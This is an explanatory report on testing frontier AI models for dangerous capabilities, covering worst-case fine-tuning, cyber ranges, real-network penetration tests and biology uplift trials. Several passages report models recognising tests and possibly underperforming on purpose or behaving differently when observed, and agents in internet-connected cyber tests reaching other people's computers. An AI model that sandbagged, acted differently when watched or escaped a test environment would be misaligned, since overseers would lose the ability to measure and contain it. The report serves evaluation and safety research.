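This is the clearest case of a developer building a hazard in order to measure it. The defence is that the weights were about to become public, after which anyone with enough money and skill could attempt the same thing, so the internal version added little to the danger. That defence assumes the model would be released, but the test was meant to help decide whether to release it. If the result had been alarming, OpenAI would presumably have withheld gpt-oss, and would then have had a more dangerous version that nobody else could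 make. Like the chemists who reversed their drug-design model, the researchers could not know how bad the result would be until they had produced it.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were basic, and a richer set-up might have improved the scores. They also did not give the rival models similar training, so gpt-oss probably looks more dangerous by comparison than it was. That omission strengthens their claim that the release added little to what was already available. Their claim that gpt-oss could not reach High is less well supported, because it depends on OpenAI having tried hard enough.

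### When a model recognises the test

A test can also mislead because the model can recognize it as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability with 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models which records came from tests. Their main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Of the models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

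The team asked the models outright, so the scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not how often it considers the possibility unprompted. The real-use records came from public collections, which may differ from what the companies' own users send. The ratings also depended on which model had written the replies in a record, which accounted for about 11% of their variation in one experiment. The exact scores deserve some caution, but all 12 models did far better than chance.

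If a model recognizes a test, its capability score could be too low or too high. It might deliberately underperform, or it might exploit some feature of the test that a real task would not have. Recognition could also distort tests of how a model chooses to behave. The model may behave well because it appears to be under observation, or badly because its actions in a simulation seem to have no consequences.

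Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues, in which similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. Recognising a test and acting on that recognition seem to be separate abilities. Most of this work concerns behaviour, so it provides little direct evidence that recognition lowers scores on hacking or biology tests.

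Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, has already limited what some testers are willing to conclude. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that the problem increasingly affects tests that look only at a model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, adds that the problem grows more serious as models reach the top of capability tests, because the remaining uncertainty is then about whether they would use their capabilities.

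Making tests look more like real use can reduce the distortion, but it brings back the containment problem. Adjusting the model's internal activity may be safer. In 2025, researchers led by Hua trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during the test as it did with real users. If this works on models that nobody has specially trained, testers could reduce the distortion without connecting anything to a real target. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often do not have.

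### How far a thorough test can be trusted

Researchers have a known limit to measure against only in the models with built-in passwords. In other experiments, the elicitation gap is the difference between a light test's result and the best result so far. If a light test gives a success rate of 30% and a thorough one gives 50%, the light test has missed at least 20 points. If some untried method would raise the rate to 70%, the light test has missed 40 points and the thorough test 20. Even the results of OpenAI's worst-case study are therefore lower bounds.

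How a score changes as the budget grows gives some idea of how much the test is still missing. If a model is still solving more tasks when the budget runs out, AISI counts the score as a lower bound. A score that has stopped rising is more reassuring, but only about the kind of effort the tester increased. On HealthBench, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added 0.3 points, but the pass rate rose by 14 points when McFadyen and colleagues let models revise their answers and counted the best one. A tester who gave each model a huge budget but only one answer could easily have mistaken the resulting score for the model's limit.

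A lower bound can be wrong if the successes are not genuine. A model may have memorised the answer or exploited a fault in the test, and a lucky run can inflate a success rate based on a few attempts. AISI says its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to give precise success rates.

Testers also have to choose a budget at which to stop. Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success helps predict what an ordinary criminal would pay for. A government might spend well past that point, so a test that stops there could still underestimate the most serious attackers.

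AISI is trying to predict the results of long runs from shorter ones. This would save money and could make testing safer, because a long run gives an agent stuck on an unsolvable task more time to look for a way out of the exercise. But some abilities do not appear in short runs at all, as with the 8% of tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra computation than older ones did, so a forecast based on last year's models would probably be too low.

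## Cyber tests on simulated networks and on real systems with permission

Capture-the-flag puzzles usually test one skill at a time, so they do not show whether a model could carry out a whole intrusion. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* therefore calls for tests that imitate a complete operation. These are often run on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks.

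In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the tester owns every machine, so an attack that stays inside it harms nobody. But the tester has to invent the network, and it differs from a real one in ways that affect the score. Some researchers have therefore let AI agents attack a real network with its owner's permission, or real products on the researchers' own equipment.

### How a range works

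AISI's specialists build a cyber range by setting up a network of machines and services and adding weaknesses that each lead to the next. The agent starts with access to the network and a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. One AISI range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

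The tester records how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end. The step count distinguishes a model that gets stuck at step 3 from one that gets stuck at step 30. But as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes, testers cannot tell from the ranges whether a model lacked hacking skill or could not keep a plan going through a long attack.

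Because the designers planted the weaknesses, they know that a route exists and can tell how far along it a model got. Planting them also means that whatever the model learns is mostly useful against a network that exists only for the test.

### From a few steps to the whole network

With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, and AISI began building harder ranges.

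AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, although Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2 in 10. Ten attempts are too few to make much of that one extra success or to rank the two models, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Still, both models finished an attack that no model had finished before April.

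Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later came close to completing the full simulation, according to The Decoder. The best open-weight models were about seven months behind on the ranges. AISI considers this weaker evidence than its results on shorter tasks because it comes from fewer scenarios.

In November, AISI tested OpenAI's newest model on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The simulated network follows many recommended security practices, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

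| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

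Twelve successes in 12 runs would not be surprising from a model with a true success rate of 90%, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out any runs that did not finish. Still, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance. The abrupt change is more worrying for a tester. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost completed The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra then solved Zero Energy in every finished run. A test gives its users no warning if one model fails every run and the next succeeds in all of them. Step counts can provide some warning on a range with a planted route, but a range without one has no fixed list of steps to count.

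The result also bears on the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal. An undefended practice network cannot test for either ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the two models compromised a more secure network without human help, and according to Constantin, the institute said this supports OpenAI's view that both are Critical. The result is better evidence of the second ability than of the first, because the test simulated only one company and the first ability involves many real critical systems.

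### What is missing from a simulated company

AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines, but Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, points out that it had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked in the network for more than 15 hours, long enough that someone in a well-run company might have noticed it and cut it off.

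How much this matters depends on how well the models avoid detection, and there is some evidence that they are worse at that than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 22 short tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The tasks are few, but if they are representative, ranges without defenders leave out the part of an attack where models have improved least, and so overstate the danger to organisations that watch their networks closely.

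Other omissions could make a range harder than real life. Most real breaches involve things like stolen passwords, deceived employees and outdated software, according to *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that organisations accumulate. It also simulated only on-premises systems, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. A model that failed there could still break into many ordinary businesses.

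The range was also easier than AISI had planned. The designers had to turn off one of Windows' protective features because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake in the range's router let the agents reach protected machines without first completing an earlier stage of the attack, even though the range had been through five months of work and an outside review. A similar mistake at the range's outer edge could have let the agents out.

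AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would make them more like the networks it most wants to learn about. But with a simulated security team, the score would depend on how good that team was.

### The argument over internet access

A model may fail a cyber test only because it is offline, a limit that a criminal using it would not face. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that threat scenarios "lose fidelity" without internet access, which defeats the purpose of testing, to find the risk before release. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) gives much the same reason for AISI's earlier practice.

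The obvious argument against internet access is that it also lets an agent reach other people's computers, as several tests showed in 2026. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but the company typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, a programme of 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of at least one incident, and ten such programmes would almost certainly produce at least one.

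Cyber tests are hard to supervise. The agent is supposed to behave like an attacker, so ordinary security software flags its legitimate work along with anything it does outside the test. Irregular found that the incidents usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of turns. Its customers also tend to want results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves people little time to read the records.

Internet access can also make the measurement worse. A model may look up the solution, and because websites change, two models that take the same test a month apart may not face the same task.

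How much realism a test loses without internet access depends on what the agent would use the internet for. If it mainly needs manuals and standard tools, the tester can put copies inside the range and lose little realism. Research on the target itself is harder to reproduce. One of Irregular's scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's sensitive data, and it began with finding out what systems the company had. To test that offline, somebody has to build a convincing piece of the web for the agent to search. Irregular reasonably claims only that controlled access is critical "at times". But it does not say how much lower the scores would be without access, and a tester needs that number to decide whether the extra realism justifies the risk.

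### ARTEMIS on a university network

Researchers can test on a real network, instead of simulating one, if the owner gives permission. In a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers wanted to compare their own agent system, ARTEMIS, with the professionals. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor made up of one or more language models assigns tasks to other models, and a separate component checks the findings before submission.

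The permission covered only 12 listed sections of the network. Everything else was off limits, including the university's other systems and those of its suppliers and cloud providers. Each participant received an account with the access of an ordinary student. The university's disclosure policy gave the testers legal protection but prohibited destructive or seriously disruptive actions. The rules also banned attempts to deceive staff or students, although this is one of the most common ways to break into a real organisation.

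A member of the research team watched each agent throughout its run, while someone from the university's IT department watched the network. The researchers could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting the machine's connection. They saw no agent leave the permitted scope or do anything unsafe.

The professionals each received $2,000 and worked for about 10 hours. Together they found 49 different weaknesses. Each found between 3 and 13, including at least one critical weakness. For a fair comparison, the researchers counted only the first 10 hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs.

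The better version of ARTEMIS, which used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, came second overall, outscoring nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The overall ranking depends on a scoring formula that gives extra credit for technical difficulty, but this version also came second on the severity of its findings and third on the number of valid ones. Another version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh, and nearly half of its submissions were false alarms.

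The study is often useful for comparing costs, but its headline figures need care. Lin and colleagues compare an AI agent at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, in 2025 prices. The $18 version placed seventh, and the version that placed second cost $59 an hour, a saving of almost nothing.

The most important finding for testers is that the agents' software mattered more on the university network than on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag exercises. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler system called CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues put down to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 with ARTEMIS outscored half of the professionals, while GPT-5 with CyAgent came last of the 15 entrants that found anything. A tester with only the Cybench scores would have had no reason to choose ARTEMIS and would have badly underestimated GPT-5. Each combination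 ran only once on the university network, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The untidiness of the university's network also affected the results. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found. But it also found one on an outdated server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers wouldn't load the page. Someone designing a clean simulated network would probably include neither machine.

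Even this test lacked realistic defences. The IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Without this arrangement, the university might have shut the experiment down within hours, and its staff could not have supervised the agents. The test was also shorter than most professional assessments, which usually last one or two weeks. The results therefore show what 2025 agents could find on a real network when nobody tried to stop them. Today's models are much stronger, so the study is already a lower bound on what AI can find on such a network.

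### Real products on the tester's own equipment

AISI has tried a less exposed real target, a staging copy of its own research platform that is kept apart from the one in everyday use. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to look for faulty settings in the copy, and they found and fixed several real problems.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* applies a similar idea to commercial products. The company sets up real phones, routers, databases and other software on its own equipment, leaving their normal defences on where possible. It gives the model a starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file, but does not say where to look. Usually nobody knows beforehand whether a solution exists. If the model reaches the goal, it finds a hidden piece of text that proves it succeeded.

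A phone in Irregular's rack may run the same software as millions of others, but an attack on it affects only Irregular. The tester can fill it with invented messages and wipe it after each run. Nobody can do that with a live service, because it holds the data of people who depend on it. Its operator can consent to a test for itself, but has a much weaker claim to consent for its users or for the other companies whose systems it relies on.

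Control also improves measurement. Searching live systems for flaws can produce striking discoveries, but the results depend on the target, timing and luck. In FrontierCyber, every model starts from the same position with the same goal. Irregular also plants small markers that show when a model has reached information it should not be able to access, so an unsuccessful run can still earn credit for partial progress.

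The company tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular also gives success rates for each level of predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the difficulty labels are not very accurate. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard. Irregular does not know the solutions, so it has to guess the difficulty in advance and adjust its estimates after seeing what the models do. Until it makes those adjustments, a result like "solved 39% of the Hard challenges" is weaker evidence of a model's level than it seems.

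Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI saw the same model take over a hardened network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Both findings can be correct, because the targets were different and Zero Energy had nobody responding to attacks. But OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on the word "hardened", which two competent testers evidently apply to different things.

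FrontierCyber results stay useful for only a limited time because real products change. A manufacturer may fix the flaw that made a challenge solvable, or someone may publish the flaw and make the challenge easier. Irregular therefore says that scores are comparable only when the models took the same version of the test at the same time.

### When a test finds a flaw that nobody has fixed

Keeping the product on a rack contains the agent's actions, but what the agent discovers can still be used elsewhere. Unlike a flaw planted for an exercise, a flaw in a real database exists wherever anyone runs the same version. While attempting FrontierCyber challenges, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices and developed working attacks on them. At least one flaw was present in the product's latest release at the time of testing.

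These discoveries are the strongest evidence that the capability is real, since nobody could have put the answers in the training data. An attacker can also use them until the manufacturers issue a fix and their customers install it. During that time, the working attack may be in the model's output, the tester's records and anything the tester has sent the model's developer. Anyone who steals those files can use the attack without needing the model.

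Irregular is reporting the flaws privately to the organisations responsible for the products. Its public account describes them only in general terms, because some may still be present in systems that people use. This is standard practice in security research, but as with the secret WMDP questions, outsiders cannot judge how serious the discoveries are. One of the published examples came from a set-up with an important layer of protection turned off, so that flaw alone would not have given an attacker full control of an ordinary installation. Readers know this only because Irregular disclosed it, and a less careful company could have left it out.

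The flaws found in the university study were easier to get fixed because the network's owner was taking part. Lin and colleagues passed each finding to the IT staff as it came in, and the university fixed all of them before publication. A manufacturer can write a fix for a database just as quickly, but cannot make thousands of separate organisations install it.

Lin and colleagues then released ARTEMIS for anyone to use. They argue that defenders need affordable tools, that similar tools already exist and that open code lets others check the results. The risk from one more tool was probably small in 2025. But in the study, GPT-5 performed far better with ARTEMIS than with a simpler agent. The release therefore also gave attackers a tested way to get better results from models they already had, and fixing the university's network did not reduce that risk.

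When a test on a real product finds a software flaw, the manufacturer can repair it, and everyone who installs the repair is then safer than before the test. The chemists who generated 40,000 toxic molecules had no equivalent way to make their list harmless. The benefit of testing real products depends on how quickly testers report what they find and how well they protect it in the meantime. They cannot simply delete the records, because Irregular's scoring relies on people examining how each model reached its solution.

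## Trials that measure how much AI helps people with biology

AI agents can hack a network on their own, but most laboratory work still has to be done by hand. Researchers who test models for biology risks therefore use uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that safety researchers use "uplift" for a gain in ability that could create or increase a risk, while others use it for any improvement in performance. The paper recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison instead. The biology trials differ in all four, so a headline like "AI helps" or "AI doesn't help" means little without those details.

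### How a trial separates help from luck

In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The control group can use only the ordinary internet, and the other group can also use AI. If people could choose their group, the most motivated or skilled might choose AI, and their success would seem to be due to the model. Without a control group, the researchers might credit the model with information that anyone could have found with a search engine.

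The group with AI and the group without it both attempt a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as a harmful one. A judge who doesn't know which group produced a result then decides whether it succeeded, because a judge who expects AI to help may grade the AI group more generously.

Chance can still produce a gap between the groups. Suppose four of 50 people succeed with AI and two of 50 succeed without it. The success rate is twice as high with AI, but if the same six people would have succeeded either way, random assignment would put at least four of them in the AI group about one time in three. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by 60% to multiplying it by ten.

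Now suppose the task was easier, and 40 people succeeded with AI and 20 without. The ratio is still two and the groups are the same size, but the range narrows to between 1.4 and 2.9. A trial therefore needs many successes as well as many volunteers. Getting enough successes is difficult in this field, because nearly every novice fails at the tasks that worry people most.

A trial's *power* is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, analogous to a test's sensitivity. When a trial with low power finds "no significant difference", chance could explain the gap between the groups, but the true effect could still be large.

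### Eight weeks at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It assigned 77 of them to use AI and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

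The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five harmless tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus. Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. Two couriers collected the finished samples and shuffled them so the staff who judged them couldn't tell which group they came from.

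| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Easiest core task, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Easiest core task, regular attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is the result that the team had committed in advance to treating as the main one. It shows no benefit from AI, but it is based on nine successes. When choosing the trial's size, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates for the two groups, 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a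 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The other measures tend to favour AI. Its users were more successful at four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. They also succeeded about six days sooner on the easiest core task. Among people who attended almost every session, the gap on that task was statistically significant, but the team did not correct for making several comparisons. Leaving out people who dropped out can also upset the balance that random assignment created.

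The estimate for a typical task combines evidence from all five tasks and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped. The researchers turned to this method after low completion rates weakened their planned analysis, so the estimate deserves less weight than the planned analysis would have had with more successes. The evidence suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices some help with lab work, but probably not much.

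### Biology questions on a computer

A second trial used models of the same generation and found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which the data company Scale AI and SecureBio had novices work on eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background spent two months on written questions, alternating between using AI and not. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI.

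People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test they averaged 27.7%, above the expert average, while people with only the internet averaged 5.1%. Across all the tasks, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose about 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper says people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of odds. The effect is still large, though people with AI were wrong about five times out of six. The written results also depend on how typical those ten people were, however many questions each of them answered.

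On the remaining set, people without AI scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. Everyone had received the scientific paper on which the problem was based, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI usually helps by finding the right source, which participants here already had. That is plausible, but the team had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

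The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of general laboratory knowledge, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while people using AI averaged 25.3%. Some of the model's ability evidently didn't reach the answers people submitted. A trial with inexperienced users therefore measures what those users can get out of a model, which may be well below what the model can do.

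The safeguards on the models made little difference. Nearly 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past them.

### Plans that nobody carries out

Writing an attack plan falls between answering exam questions and doing laboratory work. Early trials of planning found little benefit from AI. In 2024, RAND randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI, using models from the summer of 2023. There were only 15 teams, and the difference in the viability of their plans could easily have been chance (p = 0.64). OpenAI's study that year included 50 biology experts and 50 students, some of whom had GPT-4. With it, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

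By contrast, according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 trials for Claude Opus 4 showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections to the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

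Groups that small can reveal only large effects. Suppose each group has nine people whose scores typically vary by 20 percentage points around the group's average. The measured difference between the two averages would then be uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. McCaslin and colleagues, whose reporting standard mentions this trial, say that such tests can provide much valuable information but may be of limited value if outsiders can't scrutinise the method.

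Amazon has since run a far larger study with a model it had not yet released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 people with limited technical training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used AI from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan with the internet and revised it with AI the next day. Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether AI had been used, and more experts joined when the graders disagreed widely.

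Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The biological, chemical and nuclear plans showed no material improvement. The radiological plans did, so Amazon strengthened the model's protections and tested it again before a broader release.

The biology result is reassuring about that model, with some reservations. A consistent improvement of 8% of the scale would have counted as no material uplift. Also, nobody in the revision test revised a plan without AI, so the model's help can't be separated from the benefit of a second day's work. That flaw would tend to exaggerate the effect of AI, so it can't explain why the study found so little effect in biology.

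In April 2026, Anthropic reported two newer trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. According to Section 2 of a digest of the system card, people's virology protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. People did better with the older Opus model than with the newer one, so a difference of about one failure may be noise, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.5 is not much bigger. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the trial on catastrophic scenarios, no plan was judged both to have gained greatly from AI and to be likely to succeed.

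### Why the gains shrink at the bench

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the Active Site and Scale AI results and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is the natural explanation for the gap, but several others are possible.

Low statistical power explains part of the difference between the two trials' results. From a baseline of 5% accuracy, Scale AI's range for the odds is equivalent to 2.4 to 5.3 times as many correct answers. Active Site's range for finishing the core tasks ends at 2.6 times, so the two barely overlap. The true effects could be the same only if chance had skewed both results considerably. The trials also measured very different outcomes. An AI user in the laboratory could benefit at every stage and still count as a failure for not completing all three core tasks.

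Many biologists would point to *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain by doing a job and can't easily get from a text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show careful technique. But even without AI, novices did much better than expected at the task the researchers had thought would depend most on tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. They warn against relying on inexperience for security.

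A reanalysis published in November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, gives a more specific reason to doubt that poor manual skill was the whole problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, studied the participants' conversations with AI and their notebooks. They looked at one core task that began with a decision people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 AI users who got that far had asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the bench work seemed to be the obstacle.

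But many of the 56 had asked for several things, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their final attempt, and another four used the right ones in the wrong way. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded if everyone had made the right choices.

The real number would probably have been lower, because the people who spotted the right answer may also have been more careful in the lab. The reanalysis also covers only the AI group, so it does not show how much better AI users would have done than people with the internet. Still, it attributes a large share of the failures to the advice rather than to participants' lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

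If so, the bench result is out of date. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial, and the results appeared six months after the last session. The age of the models can't explain why the two trials disagree, because both used models from mid-2025. But those models may have been good enough to help with computer tasks and not yet good enough to help at the bench.

In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior researchers explains why such studies are slow. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. The researcher thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes running a trial of several models at once about every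 six months to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

The effect of lack of practice with AI is harder to assess. All the Active Site participants had four hours of training in how to use it, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. The Scale AI result, in which models did better alone, also suggests that novices don't get all the help the models could give. But on the easiest core task, people who used AI more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful. More practice might help, but encouraging people to use the model more probably wouldn't.

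The difference between paper and bench work doesn't fully explain the results of the planning trials either. Amazon's participants worked on paper and showed no material gain in biology, while Anthropic's showed a notable one. The largest and clearest gains so far are on questions with a definite right answer. Making a plan or running an experiment also requires spotting wrong advice, which is hard for novices.

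For current models, Active Site's result is best treated as a baseline. It showed how rarely novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A trial that can miss a twofold uplift is therefore less of a problem for judging that likelihood than it first appears, as long as it would reliably detect a fivefold one.

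Most of this concerns novices. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, which would presumably include trained scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with problems, while scientists from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Bench trials with experts could test this, but METR expects them to be much harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when research is new, and the work needs closer oversight.

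### What the trials put at risk

Bench trials teach people laboratory skills. Active Site's volunteers had up to 156 hours of practice, and even those who failed every task gained experience. Planning trials produce attack plans that somebody has to store or destroy. Amazon's participants wrote about 350 of them with AI help. A malicious reader could also learn from the trial reports which models help, with what, and where their advice goes wrong.

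Active Site took the most obvious precaution, which was to use non-hazardous biological materials. It also kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so that nobody carried out a complete workflow, and it supplied the laboratory and everything in it. The trial therefore can't show whether a novice could obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together. AI might help a great deal with those parts, or everyone might fail at them even with its help. Amazon went further and had nobody carry out any part of a plan, so the experts' estimates of success are informed guesses.

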